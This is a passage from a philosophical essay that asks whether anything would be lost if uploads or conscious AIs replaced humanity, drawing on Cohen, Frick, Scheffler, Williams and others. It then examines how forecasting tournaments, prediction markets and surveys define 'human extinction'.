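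Teslo (2026) raises a different objection in *Handing over humanity*. Someone who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he feared that everyone would die otherwise. Teslo objects that even optimistic visions of such a future leave little room for human self-determination. The people in it might be comfortable, long-lived and happier than we are, but they would have no say in what happened to them.

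## Is there a loss that better successors cannot make good?

Many people would regret the end of *Homo sapiens* even if they were sure that our successors would be happier than us and free to run their own lives. That regret may be a bias, as Shiller thinks, but philosophers have given several reasons for it that don't depend on how well off the successors would be. Only some of these reasons would no longer apply if the right uploads or conscious AIs carried on after us.

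### Keeping what we already have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something better. Cohen was a left-wing political philosopher, and his conservatism has little to do with party politics. He describes two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond the amount or type of value in it.

In *particular valuing*, a person values something as the particular valuable thing it is. She might want a medieval chapel to stay standing even though she has no connection with it and an architect has offered to build a more beautiful one in its place. In *personal valuing*, a person values something because of its special relation to her. She might keep the chipped mug her father drank from over a better one, without expecting anyone else to care about it.

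People can take both attitudes to humanity. A visitor from another galaxy who had studied our history might value humanity as the particular thing it is. We can also value it personally, because it includes us and everyone we have loved. Someone who values humanity in either way can agree with everything Shiller says about the lives of artificial beings and still not want them to replace us, just as the mug's owner never claimed it was better than a new one.

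Cohen accepted that this attitude has a price, since "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". He didn't think we should pay any price whatever. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, puts the idea into a formula. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x has because it is the particular thing that exists. We should then replace x only if

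y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose humanity's value is 100 and the extra weight is 30. Successors worth 120 should not replace us, but successors worth 140 should. How well this protects humanity depends on the size of the extra weight. In the earlier comparison between ten billion humans and 100 billion digital minds, each generation of humans had 500 billion units of welfare, and replacing them added 7,500 billion. If x and y measure welfare, the extra weight Δ(x) would have to be fifteen times humanity's welfare to prevent replacement. Few people who are biased towards existing things have a bias that large.

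Bader points out that the successors would also gain extra weight once they existed, and that this has strange results. Suppose the extra weight is always 30, and we can create either modest successors worth 115 or splendid ones worth 140. We should create the splendid ones, because only they are more than 30 better than us. But if we create the modest ones, we should then leave them in place, because the splendid ones would be only 25 better than them. Creating the modest ones would be a mistake that nobody would have any reason to correct once they existed.

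The same is true of regret. Before the modest successors exist, replacement looks like a loss of 130 and a gain of 115. Once they exist, the loss is still 130 but the gain is 145. So we should dread our replacement, but anyone looking back on it should be glad. This may be less odd than Bader suggests. Hardly anyone today wishes that *Homo heidelbergensis* had stayed as it was, but we would understand if its members had not wanted to be replaced by us.

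Cohen can't easily explain the change by saying that each generation should favour whatever exists in its own time, because he wanted the bias to cover future things as well as present ones. On Bader's reading, it covers anything that will exist at some time whatever we choose. If a replacement is coming in any case, both the old thing and the new one get the extra weight, and if the two weights are equal, the loss of the old thing's particular value is no cause for regret. Particular value therefore counts in favour of keeping humanity only while that is a real option. If Sutton is right that AI will inevitably succeed us, particular value gives us no reason to regret the succession, and Bader finds it unclear whether we would even have a reason to delay it.

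Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to say that they have extra value. A person's right not to be killed is a status of this kind, but it is much less clear that a species could have one. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations of why we should keep existing valuable things, which he calls existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism. He suggests that the third can solve problems he finds in the other two.

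Cohen also briefly discusses the idea that we should accept some things as given rather than shape everything to our wishes. Someone who agrees could accept descendants who evolved into a new species by natural selection. But they would object to the universe Sutton celebrates, in which designed beings take over from beings nobody designed, however good the design. Nobody thinks we should have accepted smallpox as given, though, so anyone who relies on this idea has to explain why we should accept our species as given.

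### Is humanity fit to conserve?

Cohen's bias applies only to things that are valuable on the whole. He did not think we should conserve an unjust social order just because it is valuable in some respect. Mogensen doubts that humanity qualifies, because although we have admirable qualities, we are also capable of profound evil and of callous indifference to it. If our survival would bring so much suffering that the total view recommended our extinction, he would take this as strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole in Cohen's sense.

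Mogensen quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended, because the species that committed it "has lost its worthy status". But the people the Nazis murdered belonged to the same species, and it would be perverse if a crime against them made the survival of their families and their people matter less.

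Another of Mogensen's doubts is harder to answer because it starts from conservatism itself. If species and ecosystems are among the valuable things we should conserve, then humans are destroying what a conservative cares about. Over the last 500 years, mammal, bird, reptile and amphibian species have died out at rates at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions, and the total losses could become comparable in as little as three centuries. New forms of life may well arise afterwards, as today's tropical rainforests did after the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. This would be little comfort to a conservative, because she wants to keep the forests and animals that exist now. For the same reason, she would take little comfort in the promise of splendid successors to humanity.

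These doubts weaken an objection to replacement, but they don't give us a reason to favor it. Our successors might treat the rest of nature no better than we do, so a conservative who was disappointed in humanity would still want to know whether the successors would preserve the rainforests.

### Capacities and the beings who have them

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) applies a conservative attitude directly to humanity. He thinks we have reason to ensure our long-term survival because humanity has final value, as great works of art and natural wonders do, and the appropriate response to something with final value includes wanting it to last. He prefers this reason to the alternative that we should maximise the number of happy lives.

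If happy lives were all that mattered, as the total view holds, it would make no difference whether many trillions of people lived all at once and then died out, or lived one generation after another over a very long time. Most people would much prefer the long history. Frick's view can explain this preference, because cherishing a thing doesn't commit anyone to wanting as much of it as possible.

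His view's implications for successors are less clear. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he lists the features that he thinks make humanity special: complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history. Accurate uploads would have all of these features, and a sufficiently advanced AI might too. If only these features have final value, replacing humanity with such successors need not involve any loss.

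But a thing's features can make it valuable even when what we value is the thing itself. A Vermeer is valuable because of its light and composition, yet someone who cherishes the painting would not be content if the museum burned it and hung a picture with even better light. Mogensen takes Frick to be a conservative in Cohen's sense. On that reading, Frick's list explains why humanity deserves to last, but it doesn't follow that anything else with the same features could replace humanity without loss.

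Then we need to know what would count as humanity lasting. Finneron-Burns's comparison with a forest helps. If beeches slowly spread through an oak forest over five hundred years, most people would say the forest had changed, but if a company felled it and planted a finer one there, they would say the old forest was gone. Uploads who kept up our friendships, languages and institutions might resemble the slow change. If engineers built an AI from scratch and it inherited an empty planet after a plague, it would be more like the company's new forest.

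Frick also calls our capacities unique. Finneron-Burns suggests that the Great Sphinx may be so valuable because there is only one. If humanity's value depended on uniqueness in this way, it would fall as soon as we built machines with the same capacities, which is when we would need a reason not to let the machines replace us. Frick would do better to drop the word "unique", since many things are worth keeping even though there are others like them.

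### When the lives are bad

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against all views that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people. He calls these *additional value* views and counts Frick's among them. He grants that they seem more attractive at first than the view that the value of our future is simply the total welfare of future lives, but he thinks they fail when those lives are bad.

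If everyone born from now on were certain to be miserable, Fanciullo thinks it would clearly be better for humanity to die out peacefully, and he expects people who believe in additional value to agree. He then imagines a long series of futures, from one in which every life falls just short of being worth living to one in which every life is barely worth living. Each future differs from the next only in the quality of one life. A believer in additional value has to say that humanity's survival becomes better than its extinction somewhere along the series.

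For example, suppose there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either 1 or −1, and that humanity's existence is worth an additional 10. If 499 of the lives are good and 501 are bad, their total welfare is −2, but the future is worth 8. Humanity should then carry on, even though the lives contain more bad than good. We could avoid this result by counting the additional value only when total welfare is positive. But then, if there were 500 good lives and 500 bad ones, turning one bad life into a good one would raise the value of the future from 0 to 12. Fanciullo thinks any such restriction is arbitrary.

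In the abstract of a paper published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton objects that utilitarians cannot explain why extinction would be terrible if it prevented a utopia but not if it prevented a dystopia. Utilitarians judge a future only by its total welfare, and he argues that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia.

Fanciullo's cases also compare a human future with nothing at all. When the alternative is thriving successors, both futures can be full of good lives, and the additional value doesn't have to make up for anyone's misery. A person need only think that a happy future with humans has something more than a happy future without them, which is much easier to believe. The conflict returns if humans would be wretched and the successors would not, because the additional value might then be a reason to keep wretched humans rather than have happy successors.

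### Attachment to a way of life

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In a gentler version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that in either case much of what we do would come to seem pointless. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that the imminent disappearance of humanity would be a far greater threat than the prospect of our own deaths to our ability to treat other things as mattering. He concludes that, in this specific sense, the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own.

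Whether successors would restore the point of an activity depends on the activity. A composer might be happy to write for uploads, but a cancer researcher would get less consolation from successors who cannot get cancer. A rabbi would want someone to go on keeping the Sabbath, and a cricketer would want someone to go on playing cricket. Uploads might do both. For the rabbi and the cricketer, a conscious AI with no interest in either would be little better than no successor at all, however happy the AI was.

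Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, reads Scheffler as saying that people are attached to a culturally and historically defined form of life, which they want to preserve more than to develop. This makes the account hard to use against nonhuman successors in particular. Humans in the year 5000 who had given up every practice we care about would disappoint us as much as alien machines would, and medieval monks might be just as disappointed in us.

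Scheffler also thinks that humanity gives us reasons that don't depend on attachment. Fanciullo quotes him as saying that we have reason to extend "the chain of human generations" indefinitely, in conditions that let people flourish. Uploads could continue that chain only if they counted as human, so it would again matter how broadly we defined humanity.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Anyone who prefers humanity to better successors can be accused of *speciesism*, prejudice in favour of one's own species. Bernard Williams answered this charge in his essay "The Human Prejudice", from which Finneron-Burns takes the idea that our own kind may matter to us even if it doesn't matter to the cosmos. Williams didn't think we needed any further justification. If nothing matters to the cosmos, there is no cosmic reason to prefer machine successors either.

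Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study us carefully and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. If a human agreed with them, he thought, the right response would be to ask which side that person was on. If the aliens were Shiller's artificial beings, the story would be very close to the case for replacing ourselves. Williams would not dispute that the newcomers had better lives, but he would deny that this obliges us to take their side.

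A critic will reply that a racist can also ask which side you are on, and that calling it loyalty doesn't justify wanting his own race to prevail. The comparison is partly fair. But we don't usually object when a small nation wants its language and families to last, unless its people deny others' rights or discount their suffering for the sake of their own group. Someone can likewise want humans to go on existing while believing that a digital mind's pain counts exactly as much as ours. This kind of loyalty is a reason to keep humanity going, but it doesn't excuse tormenting digital minds or deleting them to make room for more people.

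Better successors would not satisfy someone who wants her own kind to continue. But people differ on who counts as their kind. Finneron-Burns includes only beings with human bodies, while a woman whose husband and children have all uploaded their minds may feel closer to them than to any of the strangers who still share her species.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, also thinks that our reasons for wanting humanity to continue are local and personal. He thinks it doesn't matter, from an impersonal point of view, exactly when we disappear. It is reasonable to want successors who will think about us and our work, much as people want children, but that wish should give way if the successors would suffer badly.

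A conscious AI that read our books and cared who had written them could do much to satisfy this wish, but it would not replace anyone's grandchildren. Some generation of humans has to be the last, and postponing extinction by a thousand years only changes which generation has nobody to come after it. Successors who remembered the last humans might spare them that loss altogether.

### Unfinished business

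Lenman rejects the idea that the story of humanity has a shape that would allow it to end too soon. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found that idea appealing in 1978. He did not believe that we have reason to create people just because they would be happy, but he thought it would be a shame if an exciting story stopped with some of its long-term endeavours unfinished. Bennett treated this as a personal preference, which Knutzen tries to turn into a reason that other people could share.

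He distinguishes two kinds of value that a human activity may have. It has *perpetuation-value* if it is good for the activity to go on, and *progress-value* if it is good to finish it or bring it closer to completion. He assumes that art has no end point, so we can continue it but not complete it. Science has a goal, the systematic comprehension of nature, and we can get nearer to it. Getting nearer is valuable only if understanding nature is worth something apart from finishing the project, since nobody has reason to complete a worthless project merely because it is under way.

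Knutzen does not count justice among the reasons for the human story to continue. We ought to make sure that people have enough to eat, but that is a reason to feed whoever exists, not a reason for people to exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe might be a reason to continue.

He compares the generations to runners in a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners die long before the finish, but they share in the victory if the team wins. An AI could presumably run the last leg if it belonged to the team. One that learned physics from our textbooks and worked on the questions we had left open would have a good claim to belong. Aliens who completed their own physics a billion years ago would not, even if they arrived at the same theory. If they did belong, humanity's business might have been finished before humans existed.

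Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying the baton. But he thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own contribution, and says the value of scientific progress doesn't depend on which people make it. If so, it is hard to see why it should depend on their species. Finneron-Burns reports that Bruce Tonn, who also writes of unfinished business, has suggested that artificial lifeforms could deserve the same ethical consideration as future generations of humans.

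It probably matters whether the successors are conscious. Knutzen considers the objection that his view is like a plan for people holding lights to form a chain that would look beautiful from space, where nobody will ever see it. He agrees that the chain would be pointless, but replies that science is different because it aims at something of genuine value and gives meaning to the people who take part. Much of this reply would not apply if unconscious machines derived the final laws of physics after our extinction and stored them on a disk, because nobody would understand nature any better.

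Someone who cares about finishing science might even have reason to want successors. Knutzen allows that minds like ours may be unable to grasp nature completely. If AIs could finish what we never could, a person who cared only about completing science would want them to take over, though she would have no reason to get rid of humans. Once science was complete, she would no longer have a reason to want anyone to survive. Knutzen accepts this because he offers unfinished business as one reason among several.

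### What we owe to the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), which Fanciullo quotes, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that people in the past gave up a great deal to benefit later generations and, in the long run, our species. In their view, these sacrifices will have been worthwhile only if those generations exist and have lives worth living. They conclude that we wrong the people who made the sacrifices if we fail to ensure that humanity continues.

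Whether successors could meet this obligation depends partly on whom the sacrifices were for. A woman who planted an orchard for her great-grandchildren does not get what she wanted if robots enjoy the apples. A mathematician who gave up her evenings to work on a theory she expected others to complete might be satisfied with any mind that understood it. Unconscious machines would not meet the obligation in either case, because they have no lives to enjoy.

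Under English law, when a charity can no longer carry out its founder's purpose, a court may apply the money to another purpose close to the original one. By the same reasoning, if a plague wiped us out, happy successors who valued what past people had left might be the best remaining way to honour those people's sacrifices. But trustees generally can't divert a fund just because they have thought of a better use for it. Humans who engineered their own extinction for the sake of artificial beings would be like trustees who did so, since they could still have carried out the original purpose.

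Whether a successor can meet our obligations to past people also depends on the kind of obligation. Someone else can pay your debt to the bank for you, but can't keep your promise to visit your mother. Similarly, a successor that completes past people's project may meet our obligation if we owe them a certain result, but not if we owe them some effort of our own.

Knutzen is sceptical of backward-looking duties like these, and Fanciullo finds Finneron-Burns's published criticism of Kaczmarek and Beard convincing. One difficulty is that some people have made sacrifices for futures we should be glad to have prevented. Soldiers have died to preserve slavery, and we don't owe it to them to make their deaths worthwhile. A sacrifice presumably creates an obligation only if the cause was good, but we may have had enough reason to pursue a good cause even if nobody had made sacrifices for it.

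### Who could make good which loss

The table shows whether two kinds of successor, an AI and uploads, could make good each loss. Both are conscious and thriving. The AI takes up our intellectual work but is otherwise unlike us. The uploads keep our memories and much of our way of life.

| What we would lose | Conscious AI | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| The completion of science | Yes | Yes |
| Someone to remember us and our work | Yes, if it takes an interest | Yes |
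| The point of past people's sacrifices | Only if those people would have accepted it | Probably |
| The way of life we are attached to | No | Largely |
| Humanity, as something with final value | Probably not | Yes, if they continue humanity and don't merely resemble it |
| The particular people we love | No | Only if they are the same people |
| *Homo sapiens*, as a particular valuable thing | No | No |
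| The continuation of our own kind | No | Not if our kind must have human bodies |
| A world that nobody redesigned | No | No |

Successors could make good the losses near the top, only successors very like us could make good those in the middle, and nobody could fully make good those at the bottom. The boundaries depend on what a person values as well as on how she values it. Someone who values human civilisation as a particular thing, and is indifferent to the species, could think that uploads had preserved it, but someone who values the species in the same way could not think that uploads had preserved the species.

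A loss that nobody can make good may still be small enough to be outweighed. You could never replace your grandmother's ring, but you would sell it to pay for your child's operation. Similarly, a person can agree with Cohen that our extinction would be a loss whatever came next, and still think that successors with far better lives would be worth it. To oppose replacement however good the successors' lives were, that person would need to believe that humanity has a status no gain could outweigh, or that loyalty to our own kind comes first.

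The losses at the bottom of the table are also the easiest to avoid while still creating successors, because most of them would occur only if the successors replaced us. On the earlier figures, letting humans keep 1% of the world's resources would reduce total welfare by less than 1%. Someone who values *Homo sapiens* as a particular thing, or who is loyal to her own kind, has a reason to accept that reduction. It is harder to say how many humans would be enough. A few thousand people in a well-run reserve might keep the species alive for a very long time but preserve very little of the way of life that Scheffler thinks we are attached to.

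## What do forecasts, surveys and public statements count as extinction?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, would have counted humanity as extinct even if a few thousand people were still alive. Its 169 forecasters were specialists and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

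### Fewer than 5,000 people

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. For 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the tournament's extinction category "didn't require literal extinction". The threshold was 5,000 survivors, or one for every 1.6 million people alive today. An event that left 4,900 people would therefore count as extinction, even though the population would return to eight billion in a little over 1,400 years if it grew by 1% a year. If 6,000 people survived but were all too old to have children, they would be above the threshold, although the species would be functionally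 extinct.

The threshold probably made little difference to the forecasts. One argument the forecasters gave against extinction by AI was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to devote the many resources needed to kill them. If so, a disaster that spared anyone would probably spare far more than 5,000 people.

People repeating the results can easily lose track of the threshold. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger gives the tournament's figures for all causes together, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, and calls them simply the chance of human extinction by 2100.

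Changes in wording also make the tournament's results harder to compare. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked how likely human extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could cheaply do all human work) arrived by 2070, but it no longer defined extinction. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people in the tournament. Some of that increase presumably reflects their fear of such AI. But the new question also no longer mentioned a surviving population, which should have lowered the answers, and no longer required AI to be the cause, which should have raised them.

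### Who counts as human

The tournament also asked in what year humans would go extinct, which required a definition of "humans". Williams, in another post written with the institute, defines them as biological creatures that meet at least one of three conditions: they descend from people alive in 2022 through a chain of live births, they could have viable offspring with those people, or at least half of a panel of 100 biology professors would identify them as *Homo*.

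This definition is broader than *Homo sapiens* in some ways and very strict in others. Our descendants could evolve into a new species and still be human, as long as their mothers gave birth to them. People re-created from stored cells would qualify because they could have children with us. Even Neanderthals raised in a laboratory after the last of us had died would qualify, because they belong to the genus *Homo*. But an upload would not be human, because it is not biological, so humans would be extinct if everyone uploaded.

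The median superforecaster expected humans to go extinct in the year 15,000, and the median expert in 6261. In a separate public survey, the median answer among college graduates was 2500. These dates are not necessarily predictions of disaster, since the forecasters disagreed about, among other things, whether technology would produce posthuman beings. Someone who expects everyone to upload happily in 2300 should give the same answer as someone who expects a plague to kill everyone that year.

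Williams says that a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, inspired the definition. jzima (2017) asked Metaculus users about extinction from any cause in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* In October 2025 the site showed a 1% chance, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The title doesn't specify whether an upload counts as a human. If forecasters use a biological definition like the tournament's, the 1% includes any chance that everyone uploads before 2100, but not the chance that only a few thousand people survive a disaster.

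Another Metaculus question, by lbiii (2024), asks about AI and uses the threshold of 5,000 individuals. Its forecast was 2%, twice the figure for extinction from every cause. The gap is more likely to come from the two questions attracting different forecasters than from their different thresholds. The AI question also counts outcomes in which a small population survives, but this could explain the gap only if such outcomes were at least as likely as complete extinction, which is hard to believe if remote populations are so difficult to kill.

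The definition also determines which bets win on prediction markets. A commenter on Manifold, where people bet with play money, noticed that one market's rules specified biological humans, so universal uploading would count as extinction. People who had bet on extinction would then still be able to collect their winnings, as uploads.

A different market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, counts non-biological successors as part of humanity if humans "voluntarily turned into" them. This is close to the test of whether we could endorse the change. Under the market's definition, humanity would survive if everyone freely uploaded, but not if an AI uploaded everyone by force, even if the resulting minds were exactly the same. Humanity would also be extinct if the last humans gladly left the Earth to a conscious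 AI, since nobody would have turned into it.

### Extinction, or something as bad

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the two outcomes combined.

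The phrase "human species" suggests that AI successors would not prevent extinction. But "disempowerment" could apply to a few thousand survivors in a reserve, or to ten billion comfortable people who had permanently lost any say over their future. A researcher who was certain that nobody would die could therefore still answer 5%, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance that everyone will die.

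Other researchers in the survey answered a narrower version of the question, in which the disaster had to result from human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%. An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it, so a difference like this shows how much answers can depend on phrasing, even when the outcome has the same definition.

Asking about a broader set of outcomes can also make people seem to agree about extinction. Karger describes a later project in which 22 people discussed the risk from AI, many of them for 50 to 100 hours. For the period up to 2100, the concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Both groups also considered a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction but also cases in which AI halved the population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the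 sceptics 30%. Much of the convergence presumably came from the longer period, but someone could also give the whole set a high probability while thinking extinction almost impossible.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence public statement of 2023 doesn't define extinction. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests mass death, but the statement doesn't mention successors or survivors, or specify that the extinction is human.

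Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, including Sam Altman, who had predicted that we would design our own descendants. People who hoped such descendants would never exist could also have signed it, as with Anna and Ben's petition. The statement's brevity probably helped it get so many signatures, since adding a second sentence about uploads would have lost some signers.

The table shows what would count as extinction, or as the combined outcome, under each wording. It assumes that tournament forecasters used a biological definition of humans throughout.

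| Wording | Everyone uploads | Conscious AI replaces us | A few thousand people survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament question on AI | Yes, if AI causes it | Yes, if AI causes it | Yes, if fewer than 5,000 |
| Tournament question on the year of extinction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Metaculus question on extinction before 2100 | Yes, if humans must be biological | Yes | No |
| Manifold market with voluntary successors | No, if everyone chose it | Yes, unless we turned into the AI | No, unless it is a fate worse than extinction |
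| AI Impacts survey | Probably, if AI causes it | Yes | Yes, if AI permanently disempowers them |
| Center for AI Safety statement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### One set of beliefs, four answers

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 5% chance that humanity will die out this century and leave no successors, a 3% chance that conscious AI will replace us, and a 2% chance that a disaster will leave a few thousand people alive. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, and in the remaining 90% of cases humanity does well.

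| Does replacement count? | Does the remnant count? | Maya's "extinction risk" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 7% |
| Yes | No | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |

Her answer depends on which outcomes a question counts, even though her beliefs stay the same. She puts final extinction at 5% and terminal extinction at 8%. If she expects AI to be the cause in every case and the remnant to number fewer than 5,000, she should answer 10% to a question like the tournament's. If 6 of the 90 percentage points she gives to humanity doing well are for a future where people live comfortably but AI permanently runs everything, she might answer 16% to the AI Impacts question.

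People can also give the same answer when they have different beliefs. Tom thinks there is a 2% chance of an empty world and a 6% chance of replacement by conscious AI, and he does not expect a remnant. He and Maya both put terminal extinction at 8%, so a survey might record them as agreeing, even though Maya thinks the chance of an empty world is 5%.

The difference could affect what they support. Suppose a treaty against building conscious AI would prevent replacement without changing the other risks. For Tom, the treaty would reduce the risk of terminal extinction from 8% to 2%, and for Maya, only from 8% to 5%. If they cared only about avoiding final extinction, neither would have a reason to sign.

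Comparing a probability from one study with a threshold from another is also risky. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely the death of the entire world population would have to be before reducing that risk should become society's highest priority. Participants who had first answered the same question about a city of a million people gave a median of 9.5%. Maya's 10% is above that threshold, but it includes 2 points for a disaster that some people survive. Her estimate of the probability that no humans will be left is 8%, which is below the threshold.

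### How bad people think it would be

People's answers to survey questions about extinction also depend on what the researchers describe. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's prediction that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and a war with survivors.

"The Psychology of Existential Risk" reports a survey that asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. The survey used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Among participants who saw this plain version, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and everyone's death worst. When asked which difference was greater, only 23% of that group chose the difference between 80% and 100% dying. Most participants thought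 extinction was the worst outcome, but not *uniquely* bad in the sense that going from 80% to 100% makes the greater difference.

Four other groups read different versions. One group read about a catastrophe that killed zebras instead of people, and another about one that made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The fourth read a utopian version, in which survivors would recover and humanity would then live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and only the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students.

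The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | — |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | — |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | — |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Every change made people more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, though the increase for the sterility version in America was not statistically significant. Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people who see the plain version focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% did in the utopian one.

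The quality of the lost future matters a lot to people, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would mind extinction less if happy successors had that future instead, because no version mentions successors. The utopian version comes close to ruling them out. It tells participants that if everyone dies, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which would be false if successors had kept our libraries. So the 77% were judging something close to final extinction. The sentence about knowledge and culture may also explain part of the increase from 50% to 77%, because the version with only a reminder doesn't include it.

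People who want a happy future and people who want a happy future for humans would probably react to the utopian version in the same way. To tell them apart, researchers could add a fourth outcome in which everyone dies but conscious AIs preserve human knowledge and live in the same utopia. Participants who thought this was nearly as bad as an empty world would seem to care mainly about humans. Those who thought it was much better would seem to care about the happiness or the knowledge, and a version in which the AIs were happy but knew nothing about us could help separate the two. Another version could let everyone upload willingly, so that the deaths didn't dominate people's judgments.

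Coleman and colleagues made the end of humanity explicit but did not specify whether it would leave successors. In 2024, they asked 251 Americans whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within a hundred years, "such that no human being will ever live anymore". About 66% said it would be bad, 7% said good, and the rest said neither. In earlier surveys in the United States and China, 69% and 70% thought extinction would be bad. The 2024 wording describes terminal extinction, but a participant who thought of an upload as a human being could decide that universal uploading doesn't count.

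When the researchers asked participants what they had assumed, most said that extinction would come through a catastrophe that involved great suffering and killed everyone alive. The loss of all human progress was one of the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad. That reason might not apply if AI successors carried on our work, but someone who pictured a catastrophe with nothing after it would not have had to consider this.

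Torres's survey of philosophers, which Daily Nous announced, included a few questions about one kind of successor, a new posthuman species that *Homo sapiens* might become. Another question asked whether "a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good". A commenter pointed out that this could mean either good in itself or better than a world with humanity. Someone could think that a world of happy uploads would be good in itself but worse than a world with humans.

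Even a perfectly worded survey could not prove that one definition of extinction was correct. Most people once called whales fish, but biologists did not rely on popular usage to classify them. Popular usage matters more for extinction because part of the disagreement is about how to use a word. If most people picture everyone dying in a catastrophe when they hear "human extinction", Tom will mislead them by announcing an 8% risk without adding that he expects three-quarters of that risk to involve conscious successors.
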